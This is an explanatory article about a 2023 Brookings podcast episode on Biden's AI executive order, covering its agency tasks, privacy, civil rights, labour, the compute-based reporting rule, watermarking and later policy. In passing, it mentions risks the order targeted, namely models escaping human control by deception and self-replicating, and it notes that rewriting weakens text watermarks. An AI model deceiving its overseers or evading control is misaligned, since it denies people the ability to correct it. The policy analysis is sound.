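# The Brookings podcast on Biden's 2023 executive order on AI

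## The recording, its speakers and the order

*Unpacking President Biden's executive order on artificial intelligence* (2023) is a 17-minute podcast episode from the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, D.C. Brookings released it on 3 November 2023 on its show The Current. The host, Fred Dews of the Brookings communications office, talks with Nicol Turner Lee, who directs the institution's Center for Technology Innovation. They discuss Executive Order 14110, which set out federal policy for making artificial intelligence (AI) safe and putting it to good use. President Joe Biden had signed the order four days before the episode's release.

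The order was mostly a set of instructions from Biden to his own government. It gave more than fifty federal bodies tasks ranging from writing guidelines for safety tests to hiring data scientists. Turner Lee spoke to Dews before the order's first deadline, so she was interpreting its text and forecasting its effects. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

### The Current and TechTank

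Turner Lee and her colleague Darrell West host another podcast, TechTank, which the Center for Technology Innovation releases every two weeks. Dews introduced her as its co-moderator and directed listeners to it at the end, but this recording is an episode of The Current.

TechTank did not devote an episode to the order that autumn, judging by the titles and descriptions in its episode list. On 23 October, a week before the signing, Turner Lee talked to Yvette Clarke, a Democratic congresswoman from New York, about AI accountability and election integrity. On The Current, Turner Lee mentioned Clarke's legislation when Dews asked about labels for AI-generated content. On 6 November, West and Elaine Kamarck, another Brookings scholar, discussed AI and the 2024 elections. Brookings' *AI will affect the 2024 elections* (2023) describes a conversation about deepfakes and campaign messages. The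 20 November episode was about teenagers, parents and generative AI, which produces text, images or sound.

The two hosts came closest to the order on 4 December, in an episode called "Tech Outlook for 2024". According to Brookings' *Tech outlook for 2024* (2023), they considered what Congress, the Biden administration, the states and the courts might do about technology in the coming year, with generative AI among the subjects. Lawfare's *TechTank* page for the episode also lists bias, safety, transparency and competition policy.

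### Turner Lee and West

Turner Lee studies who gets access to technology and whom it harms. Her subjects include broadband, civil rights and the use of algorithms in criminal justice. She told Dews that she had spent thirty years in technology policy and digital activism. The book she advertised at the end of the interview came out as *Digitally Invisible: How the Internet Is Creating the New Underclass*.

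West, a senior fellow in the same center, works on AI, robotics and the future of employment. He wrote *Turning Point: Policymaking in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* with John Allen. He takes no part in the recording, but his opinion of the order appears in Brookings' *Will the White House AI Executive Order deliver on its promises?*, a collection of short reactions by fourteen scholars, including Turner Lee. Brookings publishes such pieces as solely their authors' views, so it has no position on the order, and some of Turner Lee's colleagues read it quite differently from her. West and Turner Lee were still presenting TechTank together in February 2026, when they recorded that year's outlook (Brookings, 2026).

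### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written directive through which a president sets policy for the executive branch. The Constitution does not mention such orders, and no statute gives the president a general power to issue them. According to *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), American practice accepts the power as part of the office, though an order's legal effect varies with the circumstances.

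A valid order has the force of law, but it must rest on a power that the Constitution gives the president directly or that Congress has delegated by statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) describes the main limits. A president cannot use an order to spend more than Congress has appropriated, and any later president can generally amend or revoke an order. For example, George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors in 1992 to tell employees that they did not have to join a union, Bill Clinton reversed him in 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton in 2001, and Barack Obama reversed Bush in 2009. An order can also fail to achieve its aim while it is in force. Obama issued one in his first week as the first step towards closing the detention facility at Guantánamo Bay, which was still open when the paper was published fifteen years later.

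These limits largely explain why Biden leaned so heavily on agencies. A president can require the Secretary of Labor to write guidance for employers, but he cannot make employers follow it unless a statute authorizes him to. Biden drew twice on older statutes that apply to companies. He used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law on industry and national defence, to demand reports from developers of the largest AI models, and he used emergency economic powers as the basis for planned rules on cloud providers with foreign customers. Nearly everything else went through the departments.

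Even within the government, Biden's authority was uneven. The order's definition of "agency" leaves out independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission, which polices competition and consumer protection. Biden could only encourage these bodies to act. Aaron Klein, who writes on financial regulation at Brookings, calls this exclusion a common practice for executive orders in Brookings' *One year later, how has the White House AI Executive Order delivered* (2024). In one sentence on the screening of tenants by algorithm, the Secretary of Housing and Urban Development "shall" issue guidance, while the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau "is encouraged to". Between these two levels of obligation, some officials had to "consider" a step but did not have to take it.

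The order's closing provisions are standard but important. Agencies had to carry out the order within existing law and available funding, and nobody gained a right to sue the government if it failed to do so.

### Eight areas, named agencies, dates

*Executive Order 14110* (2023), as printed in the Federal Register, opens with eight principles, followed by eight sections of tasks in the same order. The table gives one task from each section. Two of the bodies in the table come up often. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) is the White House office that oversees how agencies spend and manage.

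| Policy area | One of the tasks | Who had to do it | Days from signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | Guidelines for developing and testing safe AI systems | Commerce Department, through NIST | 270 |
| Innovation and competition | Pilot of a shared pool of computing power and data for AI researchers | National Science Foundation | 90 |
| Workers | Principles and best practices for employers that use AI | Labor Department | 180 |
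| Equity and civil rights | Report on AI in criminal justice, from sentencing to police surveillance | Attorney General | 365 |
| Consumers, patients, passengers and students | Task force on AI in health and human services | Department of Health and Human Services | 90 |
| Privacy | Guidelines for judging methods that share data about a group while shielding individuals | Commerce Department, through NIST | 365 |
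| Federal use of AI | Guidance to agencies on using AI and managing its risks | OMB | 150 |
| Leadership abroad | Plan for promoting international AI standards | Commerce Department | 270 |

In almost every area, the order directs an official to deliver a product by a set date. The Congressional Research Service's *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (2024) counts more than 100 specific actions, including 27 dated or assigned requirements in the safety section. To coordinate the departments, Biden set up a White House AI Council of 28 named officials, chaired by his deputy chief of staff for policy. Cameron Kerry, who works on privacy at Brookings, wrote in the Brookings collection that the order amounted to "full mobilization of the federal government around AI".

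Kerry also wrote that the timelines were less than a year, and a year later he put the longest at 270 days. Most of the tasks were due within that time, the shortest in 30 days. But several had deadlines of 365 days, and the National Science Foundation had 540 days to establish four new AI research institutes.

Some tasks also depended on others, which lengthened the schedule, most clearly for labeling AI-generated content. The Commerce Department had 240 days to report on the available techniques, including watermarking (embedding information in AI output so that its origin can be checked). It then had 180 days to turn the report into guidance, and OMB had another 180 days to tell agencies how to label and authenticate their own official content. The Congressional Research Service calculates the three deadlines as 26 June 2024, 23 December 2024 and 21 June 2025. The last fell five months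 into the next presidential term, so even if agencies met every deadline, they would have needed the next president's consent to complete the work.

### The documents behind it

Much of the order's content predated it. In October 2022 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding statement of five principles for protecting the public from harmful automated systems, including principles on algorithmic bias, privacy and access to human oversight. Turner Lee told Dews that the Blueprint had come out "a few months ago", though it had been published a year earlier. In January 2023 NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework, which organisations could use to identify and reduce the risks of their AI systems. In July 2023 leading American technology companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security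 and trust.

None of the three required much of federal agencies. The order changed that for the first two. Biden told OMB to set minimum practices for any government use of AI that affects people's rights or safety, and to derive them, where appropriate, from the Blueprint, which had been only advice in 2022, and the NIST framework. Possible practices included testing for discrimination, telling people when AI is in use, monitoring systems once they are running, and giving people who receive an adverse decision access to human review and a remedy.

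The order treated the company commitments more lightly, leaving them voluntary in the United States and directing the Secretary of State to encourage other countries to support similar ones. Andrew Wyckoff, another contributor to the Brookings collection, still saw the whole order as a step towards implementing them.

Biden also built on Trump's December 2020 order about the government's own use of AI. That order already required agencies to publish lists of their AI uses, as Sorelle Friedler points out in the Brookings anniversary collection. Biden kept that requirement and told OMB to expand it. He also had each agency appoint a chief AI officer, whose job included responsibilities that Trump's order had created.

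### How long the order is

People who discussed the order that week gave different figures for its length. Turner Lee said "a hundred pages" and Dews said "hundreds". Tom Wheeler, a Brookings visiting fellow, wrote of a 111-page order, and Kerry later settled on 110. The notice for CNAS's *ChinaTalk* (2023), a podcast episode from the day after the signing, gives the length as 50 pages.

The official text of the order fills 36 pages of the Federal Register (75191 to 75226), and the version first released took up about 110. Courtney Radsch, also writing in the Brookings collection, put the order at 20,000 words, or roughly 550 per Federal Register page and 180 per page of the first release. Turner Lee's figure is a fair rounding of the first release, which was the version circulating that week, but Dews's "hundreds" fits neither version. Kerry calls the order the longest in history.

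### The week of 30 October 2023

Biden signed the order on the Monday in a packed East Room, with Vice President Kamala Harris beside him. The audience included company executives, lawmakers, cabinet members and campaigners for children's safety online. Axios' *Biden signs AI executive order, sparking agency work* (2023) reported that technology groups praised the order, while noting that its success would depend on how the government carried it out. Turner Lee gave her first reaction that day on the PBS NewsHour, in an interview that Bennett, Cuevas and Jacobson published as *Biden signs order establishing standards to manage artificial intelligence risks*.

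On the same day, the leaders of the G7, the group of large industrial democracies then chaired by Japan, issued a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Wyckoff thought the code mirrored many elements of Biden's order. He credited the White House and the State Department with the coordination, but he also gave Japan a good share of the credit because it had first presented AI guidelines to G7 ministers in 2016.

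The British government's AI Safety Summit came later in the week, and Harris travelled to Britain and gave a speech on AI. Emerson Collective's *Unpacking Biden's AI plan* (2023), another podcast released on 3 November, called the timing of the order strategic. Radsch similarly said that the United States could have a more effective conversation at the summit with an order in hand. On 13 November, Brookings hosted Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, at an event about the summit, recorded in Brookings' *AI Safety Beyond the UK Summit* (2023).

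Brookings published its scholars' written reactions in the same few days. Turner Lee mentioned the collection to Dews, who promised listeners a link in the show notes. Turner Lee had been giving interviews about the order since Monday, and she reminded Dews that she had had "a few days to read it".

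## What Nicol Turner Lee argued in the episode

Dews began by asking what problem the order was meant to solve. Turner Lee named several that already existed: software used to help decide who gets credit or a mortgage, facial recognition used to pick out criminal suspects, AI tools in schools and hospitals, and generative systems that copy a person's face or voice. She called the order "a ramp, like a pathway" towards dealing with them.

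### A ramp towards legislation

Turner Lee called the order guidance, "or perhaps the beginning of values and norms", and did not expect it to stop a biased lender or a forged video by itself. She assumed that Congress would follow with enforceable law. Until then, federal agencies could spread the norms by example. They would adopt a practice first, such as labeling AI-generated content, and companies would copy it or improve on it.

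Turner Lee argued that the order's main value was its effect on Congress. It would "nudge" legislators to draft bills or act on the ones they had, and it gave them some language to start from. She was cautious about the timing because the House had just gone three weeks without a speaker, Congress still had a budget to pass, and she thought "the little wins" would get through before the harder ones. But she saw Republicans and Democrats as equally concerned about AI, and she pointed to Senator Chuck Schumer's summits on the subject.

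Near the end of the interview, Turner Lee argued that because Biden had acted without Congress, "a new president, a new wave of other issues" would weaken the order unless legislators stepped in.

This argument is better than simple praise for the order. A president who lacks the votes to pass a law can still tell his departments to define terms, study harms and try out safeguards on themselves. Congress can build on that work if it legislates later, and even if it never does, the government has at least improved its own conduct for a while.

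Mark MacCarthy, another Brookings scholar, doubted that Biden had given legislators much to build on. In the Brookings collection of November 2023, he complained that, apart from a privacy law for children, the order did not identify where the administration needed new powers. He was largely right about the text, but Biden did ask officials for proposals. The Labor Department's report on displaced workers had to include "potential legislative measures", and the Attorney General could add requests for legislation to his report on AI in criminal justice. The first report was due in late April 2024 and the second a week before that year's presidential election, which left Congress little time to act on either before Biden's term ended.

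### Privacy

Turner Lee argued for a privacy law because, she said, AI systems "work off of our personal data". She wanted a national standard for what others may collect about people, including biometric information, and said that without one the field was "still a Wild West".

Dews said the order called on Congress to pass privacy legislation, and Turner Lee agreed. Section 9, the order's privacy section, contains no such call. Kerry found it in the accompanying White House fact sheet, where Biden repeated his support for a comprehensive law.

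Section 9 is mostly about the government's own use of data. Turner Lee singled out its support for privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people use data while exposing less about the individuals in it. She liked the idea of building privacy in from the start, and called this part of the order "a pretty assertive recommendation". The order in fact required the National Science Foundation to fund a research network on these technologies within 120 days, and NIST to write guidelines on one of them, differential privacy, within a year.

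NIST describes differential privacy as adding random "noise" to data so that individuals are hidden but the statistics remain useful. For example, an agency might want to publish how many people in a county receive a disability benefit, when the true number is 412. An outsider who already knows the status of everyone except one neighbour could work out hers from the exact figure, because it would be 411 if she did not receive the benefit. To prevent this, the agency adds a random number before publishing, so the published figure might be 409 or 415.

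A parameter called epsilon (ε) controls the noise. The probability that the agency publishes any given figure with the neighbour in the data can be at most e^ε times the probability without her, and vice versa. If ε is 0.5, the ratio is at most about 1.65, so the outsider learns little about her. Noise drawn from the Laplace distribution, a common choice, would then keep the published count within six of the true one about 95% of the time. An error of six hardly matters in a count of 412 but would make a count of four useless. Gary Howarth, who co-wrote the guidelines, says that small groups also stand out more and may need extra noise.

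NIST had a draft of its differential privacy guidelines ready by December 2023 and presented it as a response to Biden's order. Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) completed the final version, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, on 6 March 2025, four months after the order's deadline and six weeks after Trump revoked it. The guidelines help organisations that share statistics. Turner Lee's larger concern was how much data companies collect, which the guidelines do not limit.

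Kerry was more interested in a part of section 9 that Turner Lee did not mention, a review of the personal information that agencies buy. Data brokers sell agencies records about individuals, which can include the location of their devices, either directly or through contractors. Biden told OMB to identify these purchases and examine how agencies store, use and share the data. Kerry called the review long overdue. But it did not cover data used for national security, and Biden set no deadline for it, only for a related public consultation on privacy assessments.

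The government's handling of personal data is still in dispute. On 3 December 2026, April McClain Delaney, a Democratic congresswoman from Maryland, introduced the Federal Data Stewardship Act. In her press release, *Representative April McClain Delaney Introduces Bill to Strengthen Privacy Protections* (2026), she accused the Trump administration of "blatant disregard" for the privacy of Americans' data.

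Turner Lee was too hopeful about a comprehensive federal privacy law. "We are so close in this country to getting that," she told Dews. Congress had come close in 2022 with the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, and a bipartisan attempt to revive the effort failed in 2024. As Quinlan (2026) reported in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, a third bill, the SECURE Data Act, then ran into an old disagreement between Republicans, who wanted a single national standard, and Democrats, who objected to overriding stronger state laws. In September 2026, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP, a data-privacy nonprofit, called the chance of a comprehensive law by the end of the year "vanishingly small".

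States have continued to pass privacy laws without Congress. Laws in Oklahoma, Louisiana and Alabama take effect in 2027, and Vermont's follows in 2028. In Congress, children's privacy, which Turner Lee called one of the "bits and pieces" then moving there, has gone further than the comprehensive bills but is not settled. The House passed a bill on it in June 2026, but according to Law360's *House Sends Kids Online Safety Bill To Skeptical Senate*, key senators already opposed it because they thought it was too weak on large technology companies.

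### Civil rights

On civil rights, Turner Lee was more doubtful about the order. She welcomed it as an extension of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, but Biden had addressed it mainly to federal agencies, and "the people that we often worry about the most" were in private companies whose systems outsiders cannot inspect. She also warned that a company can break civil rights law without collecting any sensitive information about the groups it harms.

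Tenant screening is a good example. Landlords often buy a report on each applicant from a specialist company. These reports typically include convictions, eviction records and credit history, according to the National Low Income Housing Coalition's *HUD Issues Guidance to Curb Potentially Discriminatory Tenant Screening Practices* (2024). Suppose a company's model rejects anyone a landlord has taken to court for eviction in the past seven years. Suppose also that 200 of 1,000 Black applicants and 80 of 1,000 white applicants have such a case on record. The model would reject 20% of the Black applicants and 8% of the white applicants, although it has no data on race.

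Some of those tenants won their cases, so the record may be a poor predictor of who will pay the rent. If the company counted only evictions ordered by a judge, the rejection rates might fall to 9% and 6% at no cost to landlords. The original rule may be a case of what lawyers call disparate impact, in which a neutral rule falls harder on one group without sufficient justification. Disparate treatment means deciding by race itself. Turner Lee wanted the government to be able to challenge both.

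Disparate impact is the harder of the two to notice here. The rejected applicant sees only her own refusal and cannot compare it with the other 1,999 decisions. She may not know that software was involved because, as Turner Lee told Dews, "we don't disclose that". The company cannot easily make the comparison either, because it has no record of anyone's race. A real model may combine hundreds of variables, so the disparity may not come from any single rule.

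Rashawn Ray, another contributor to the Brookings collection, proposed that AI tools meet the 5% significance level common in academic journals before anyone uses them in policing, courts, health care or employment. The gap in the screening example would easily meet that standard, because chance would almost never produce it. But a significance test cannot show whether the landlord has a good enough reason for the rule, and much of the legal argument would be about that.

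In her contribution to the collection, Turner Lee asked how to identify a civil rights violation in an opaque system, who decides that it deserves punishment, and what recourse the injured person has. She thought Congress would have to guide the agencies on these questions.

Section 7 of the order leaves most of this open. In the Federal Register text, Biden tells the Attorney General to support agencies in enforcing existing law against AI-related discrimination, and to have the heads of federal civil rights offices meet within 90 days. He also tells agencies to prevent AI discrimination in federal programs and benefits, but expressly excludes their civil and criminal enforcement powers from this instruction. For mortgages and other credit, he only encourages two regulators to consider requiring companies to check their models for bias.

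Klein argued that if regulators held newer AI models to difficult standards but exempted FICO, the dominant American credit score, lenders would continue to refuse creditworthy people, disproportionately people of color. Critics already accuse FICO of perpetuating racial bias. Turner Lee's concern about opaque new systems is compatible with Klein's, but only if regulators also test the old systems.

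The order did affect private companies in housing, because the Fair Housing Act already bound them. It gave the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) 180 days to explain how the act applies to tenant screening and online advertising. HUD dated its screening guidance 29 April 2024, the first working day after the deadline, and addressed it to screening companies as well as landlords (HUD, 2024). It announced the screening and advertising guidance together on 2 May (HUD, 2024).

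Six months later, Turner Lee still argued in the Brookings anniversary collection (2024) that the order "lacks the necessary enforcement to ensure consistent protection", and she repeated her questions about opaque systems. Radsch noted in the same collection that, by the administration's count, agencies had completed all 150 of their requirements. The two judgements are consistent because HUD, for instance, could complete its task by publishing guidance, even if no rejected tenant obtained a remedy.

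HUD has since withdrawn eight fair-housing documents, effective 17 September 2025, including the advertising guidance, according to its official notice. The law firm Orrick (2026) reports that HUD withdrew documents that failed any of three tests, including whether they reduced the burden of compliance. An article on JD Supra, a legal commentary site, adds that the withdrawals included guidance on criminal history in tenant screening.

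The Fair Housing Act remains in force, but HUD has also moved away from the kind of claim that the screening example would require. Cooley's *HUD Clarifies Scope of Fair Housing Act's Steering Prohibition* describes a HUD letter that refers to Biden's 2021 directive against "practices with an unjustified discriminatory effect". HUD now regards that directive as superseded by an order Trump issued in April 2025.

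### Workers

Turner Lee brought up workers when Dews asked what else listeners should know about. She mentioned surveillance and pay, and credited the order with acknowledging that automation would "come with some cost". She added that the Labor Department had been told "to sort of do something about this".

Section 6 of the order required the Labor Department's best practices for employers to cover job losses, working conditions and the data that employers collect about their staff. Other agencies had to consider encouraging the use of these practices, but employers did not have to follow them. The guidance on pay had more force because it rested on the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938. Biden told the department to make clear that employers who monitor staff with AI must still pay them for all the hours they work. For example, software that counts keystrokes might record an hourly employee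 as idle while she reads a contract, but her employer would still owe her for that time.

On job losses, Biden asked for two reports within 180 days. The chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers had to describe AI's effects on the labor market, and the Labor Department had to assess whether existing programs, including unemployment insurance and job training, could help workers displaced by AI.

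Anton Korinek, an economist who also wrote for the Brookings collection, welcomed this work but thought the government should prepare for larger effects on jobs. He wrote that nobody knew how fast AI would advance and that it might become able to do "virtually all white-collar work relatively soon". That would be a problem for section 6, because retraining helps only if there are other jobs to move into. Turner Lee spoke of "labor market impacts" without saying how large she expected them to be.

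White-collar employment has since weakened. A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict, a shortfall of about 4.5% (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

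Payroll records provide more direct evidence about AI's role. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, after controlling for shocks to individual firms. Employment of experienced workers stayed stable. This makes AI a more plausible cause for young workers in particular, though neither result is close to the disruption Korinek had in mind. He warned about what AI might become able to do, and employment can take years to reflect that.

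The Burning Glass and RAISE US researchers also found that employers were mostly not hiring people, rather than laying them off. Unemployment insurance, the first program Biden told the Labor Department to examine, is designed for people who lose a job, so it does little for a graduate who never gets one. Gene Sperling, a former economic adviser to Biden, wants the government to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services.

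## Did the order bind AI companies?

Dews told Turner Lee that the order's provisions were "voluntary guidelines", and she did not correct him. That was accurate for most of the document, but the order's one binding requirement for AI developers, that they report to the government on their largest models, barely comes up in the episode. Turner Lee came closest to discussing it near the end, when she said that Biden had acted without Congress because he had "pretty much enacted the Defense Production Act". Congress enacted that law in 1950, and Biden used it only for the reporting rule.

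This is a serious gap in the episode, because Turner Lee's colleagues disagreed more sharply about the rule than about anything else in the order.

### The reporting rule

Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a potential "dual-use foundation model". The Federal Register text defined this as a model that had at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), worked across many subjects, and performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and escaping human control by deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

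A developer had to describe its current and planned training and how it protected that work from intruders. It had to report who owned and held the model's weights (the parameters a thief would need to copy it) and how it protected them. It also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous or faulty behavior. Until NIST wrote guidance for such tests, the order required any results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Anyone with a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power.

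However, the rule only required developers to report. Until the NIST guidance came out, a developer had to disclose any tests it had run, but section 4.2 did not expressly require it to run any. A company whose model gave good instructions for making a pathogen could comply by reporting that, and the section did not let Commerce block the model's release.

It is hard to know before training whether a model will be dangerous, so Biden set interim thresholds based on computation. They covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. For computing clusters, the threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second in a single data center with fast internal links. The Commerce Department was to replace these figures with its own and update them regularly.

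A common way to estimate a model's training computation is to multiply its parameters by the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words) and then by six. Training takes about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Some models use only part of their network for each token, so only the active parameters count. For example, training a model with 1 trillion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^25 operations, and its developer doesn't have to report it. With 20 trillion tokens, training takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and the developer must report. For a model of this size, the reporting threshold falls at about 16.7 trillion tokens, though it doesn't correspond to any particular change in the model's abilities.

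Biden aimed the general threshold at the next generation of models, and probably no model on the market had crossed it when he signed the order. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, then the leading model, with about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. The biological threshold was a thousand times lower, and developers crossed it sooner. EvolutionaryScale used about 10^24 operations to train its 2024 protein model, ESM3.

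The cluster threshold matched the general threshold of 10^26 operations fairly well. A cluster at the threshold would need eleven and a half days to perform that many operations at full capacity, or about a month at a more realistic 40%. It would contain roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the standard chip for AI training at the time.

### Too little compulsion, or too much

MacCarthy approved of the reporting rule but complained in the Brookings collection that the order's other requirements on AI companies were "pretty slim pickings". Wheeler called the rule the order's most consequential part and made a similar complaint about the rest, where agencies could offer only guidance and standards.

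They were largely right about developers. The order's other compulsory measures applied mostly to other businesses. Biden planned rules that would have made cloud providers report foreign customers who trained large models. He told agencies to work towards mandatory AI safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. Agencies that fund life-science research had to make their grantees buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that followed a new screening framework. These measures could have become quite strict, but each needed further action from an agency, and the timetable for the infrastructure guidelines ran to late December 2024. They also had security purposes, which MacCarthy had exempted from his criticism. The order required almost nothing new of a company selling software to screen job applicants.

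The reporting rule had some force. MacCarthy noted that an administration official had threatened to enforce it in court. Under the Defense Production Act, anyone who willfully refuses to comply can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both. The fine is trivial for a company that can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations, but the prison term would presumably matter to its executives.

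John Villasenor, another contributor to the collection, argued that Congress wrote the Act to help the country produce goods for national security, and that Biden had stretched it into "a comprehensive new regulatory framework" for AI developers.

The first part of this argument is better than the second. The Act does let a president demand information from companies, and Commerce has long used that power to survey industries that matter to defence, so the rule is easier to defend than Villasenor suggests. But those surveys usually examine an industry's capacity at one time, whereas Biden wanted continuing reports on unfinished products that companies would sell mostly to civilians. That was a new use of the power, and no court ruled on it before the order's repeal. "Comprehensive" is an exaggeration, because developers did not need permission to train or sell anything.

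Villasenor also warned that the reports would amount to "a target list" for foreign spies and hackers. He had good reason to doubt the government's security, because earlier in 2023 Chinese hackers had broken into the email account of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department was to collect the reports. The locations of clusters are probably less sensitive than the rest, because data centers with 100,000 chips are difficult to hide and companies often announce them. Descriptions of how each developer guards its weights would be much more useful to a thief, especially if they were all in one place.

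Some of this disagreement is about who should act rather than what companies should do. Wheeler wanted Congress to provide enforceable powers, and a new statute would also resolve Villasenor's objection to stretching an old law. The security risk would remain, because to check how companies protect their models, the government would still have to collect that information.

### Watermarks and the 2024 election

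MacCarthy's example of an optional measure was watermarking, which had prompted Dews's remark about voluntary guidelines. Dews read a line about guidance "to clearly label AI generated content" and asked whether it covered everyone or only the government. Turner Lee said there was "not a lot of clarity as to who it relates to". MacCarthy and West said it covered only the government.

The text of section 4.5 supports MacCarthy and West, because its labeling instructions concern content that agencies "produce or publish". The line Dews read comes from the White House fact sheet, which is vaguer there but adds that agencies would set an example for the private sector, as Turner Lee also expected. The order could still have affected companies that sell to the government, because it required the council that writes federal purchasing rules to consider changing them to take the guidance into account.

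Turner Lee also doubted whether an ordinary person would look for a watermark at all. She compared it to the word "draft" printed across a document, but watermarks in AI output are often invisible. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes one for text. Before the model chooses each token, software uses the previous token to split the vocabulary into two random-looking lists, then makes the model more likely to choose from one of them. If the lists are equal in size, a 200-token passage without the watermark should contain about 100 tokens from the favored list. A passage with 140 would almost certainly be watermarked, since chance would produce that many less than once in ten million passages.

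Readers can't see the watermark, so someone has to suspect the passage and run it through a detector that can reproduce the lists. Heavy rewriting weakens the signal, and a person who runs a freely available model on their own computer can leave the watermark out. Turner Lee mentioned an alternative, a plain statement that AI produced the text, which is easier to notice but also easier to delete.

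NIST reviewed these techniques in *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content*, published as a draft in April 2024 and in final form that November. The report covers watermarks, records of a file's origin and software that tries to detect AI content, and concludes that no single technique would be enough. Trump revoked the order before OMB issued its labeling guidance, which was due in June 2025. The revocation ended OMB's obligation to issue it, so the government did not complete the limited program that MacCarthy and West had criticized.

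West worried mainly about elections. He expected "a tsunami of disinformation" in 2024 and thought the order would do little to stop it, because the order could not bind campaigns, private individuals or foreign governments. He wanted Congress to require disclosure of AI-generated content in campaign messages.

Studies made after the vote give little support to the AI part of this forecast. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, found no intent to deceive in 39 of the cases, which came from elections around the world. Some of those 39 were campaigns translating speeches. They thought people could have made most of the deceptive content cheaply without AI. Researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, in *AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2024), found no evidence that AI disinformation had measurably changed the American result, although they had little data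 on how it affected voters. Meta said AI content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation that fact-checkers rated on its apps during major elections that year. This figure excludes whatever the fact-checkers missed.

West's claims about disinformation in general were better supported. After the election, he argued in *How disinformation defined the 2024 election narrative* (2024) that false stories had shaped how voters saw the candidates. Many of these stories did not need AI. American intelligence agencies said that Russians had made a video of a man tearing up ballots in Pennsylvania. The video was staged rather than generated with AI, so better labels for AI content would not have exposed it.

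In the best-known American case that did involve AI, a robocall in January 2024 imitated Biden's voice to discourage Democrats from voting in the New Hampshire primary. Within weeks the Federal Communications Commission, an independent regulator, ruled that a 1991 law on artificial voices in phone calls applied to AI voices. It later fined the consultant responsible $6 million. The 1991 law gave the regulator more power over a private person than anything in section 4.5 of the order did.

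### What became of the reporting rule

The government began using the reporting power before it had written a regulation. In January 2024, the White House announced that it had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers of the most powerful AI systems to report to the Commerce Department, including on safety tests. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security then ran a pilot survey. It proposed a permanent rule in September 2024.

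Under the proposal, companies would have told the bureau every quarter whether they were training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planned to within six months. Owners of large computing clusters would also have reported. After receiving a report, the bureau would have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. The bureau expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies. The six-month provision also clarified the order's wording. Biden had asked about planned training, but his interim threshold applied to a model that "was trained" with a given amount of computation.

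The bureau never finalized the rule. The order bound a few developers for about a year. Their reports were confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the government learned anything important from them.

The main threshold would have worked badly by 2026. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic would not have had to report those models under Biden's interim figure, though it might still have had to report its clusters.

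Commerce could have lowered the threshold, as Biden had allowed. But each reduction would have covered more developers, many with models that weren't especially dangerous, and better training methods would soon have made the new threshold too high. Kaplan added that public estimates of the computation behind Claude models had typically been too high. Such errors would make it hard for outsiders to check whether a company owed the government a report.

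### Executive Order 14409

Trump addressed dangerous models in Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June 2026. He asked companies to give the government early access to certain models, but Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) noted that he did not require them to share information. The main official in charge is the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects sensitive government networks. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, stressed that an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian body such as NIST, makes the final decision on which models qualify.

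| | Biden's reporting rule (2023) | Trump's framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Duty on companies | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| What brings a model in | Amount of computation used in training | Result of a classified test of cyber capability |
| What the government receives | Reports on training, security and safety tests | Access to the model for up to 30 days |
| When | From the planning of a model onwards | Before release to "trusted partners", such as infrastructure companies |
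| Main risks | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control | Cyberattacks |

A direct test of capability avoids the problem Kaplan's figures show, because a model trained with 10^25 operations can still qualify if it is good at hacking. But the government needs a working model to test, whereas a company can calculate its planned computation before training starts. The test is also narrow, since a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking might not qualify.

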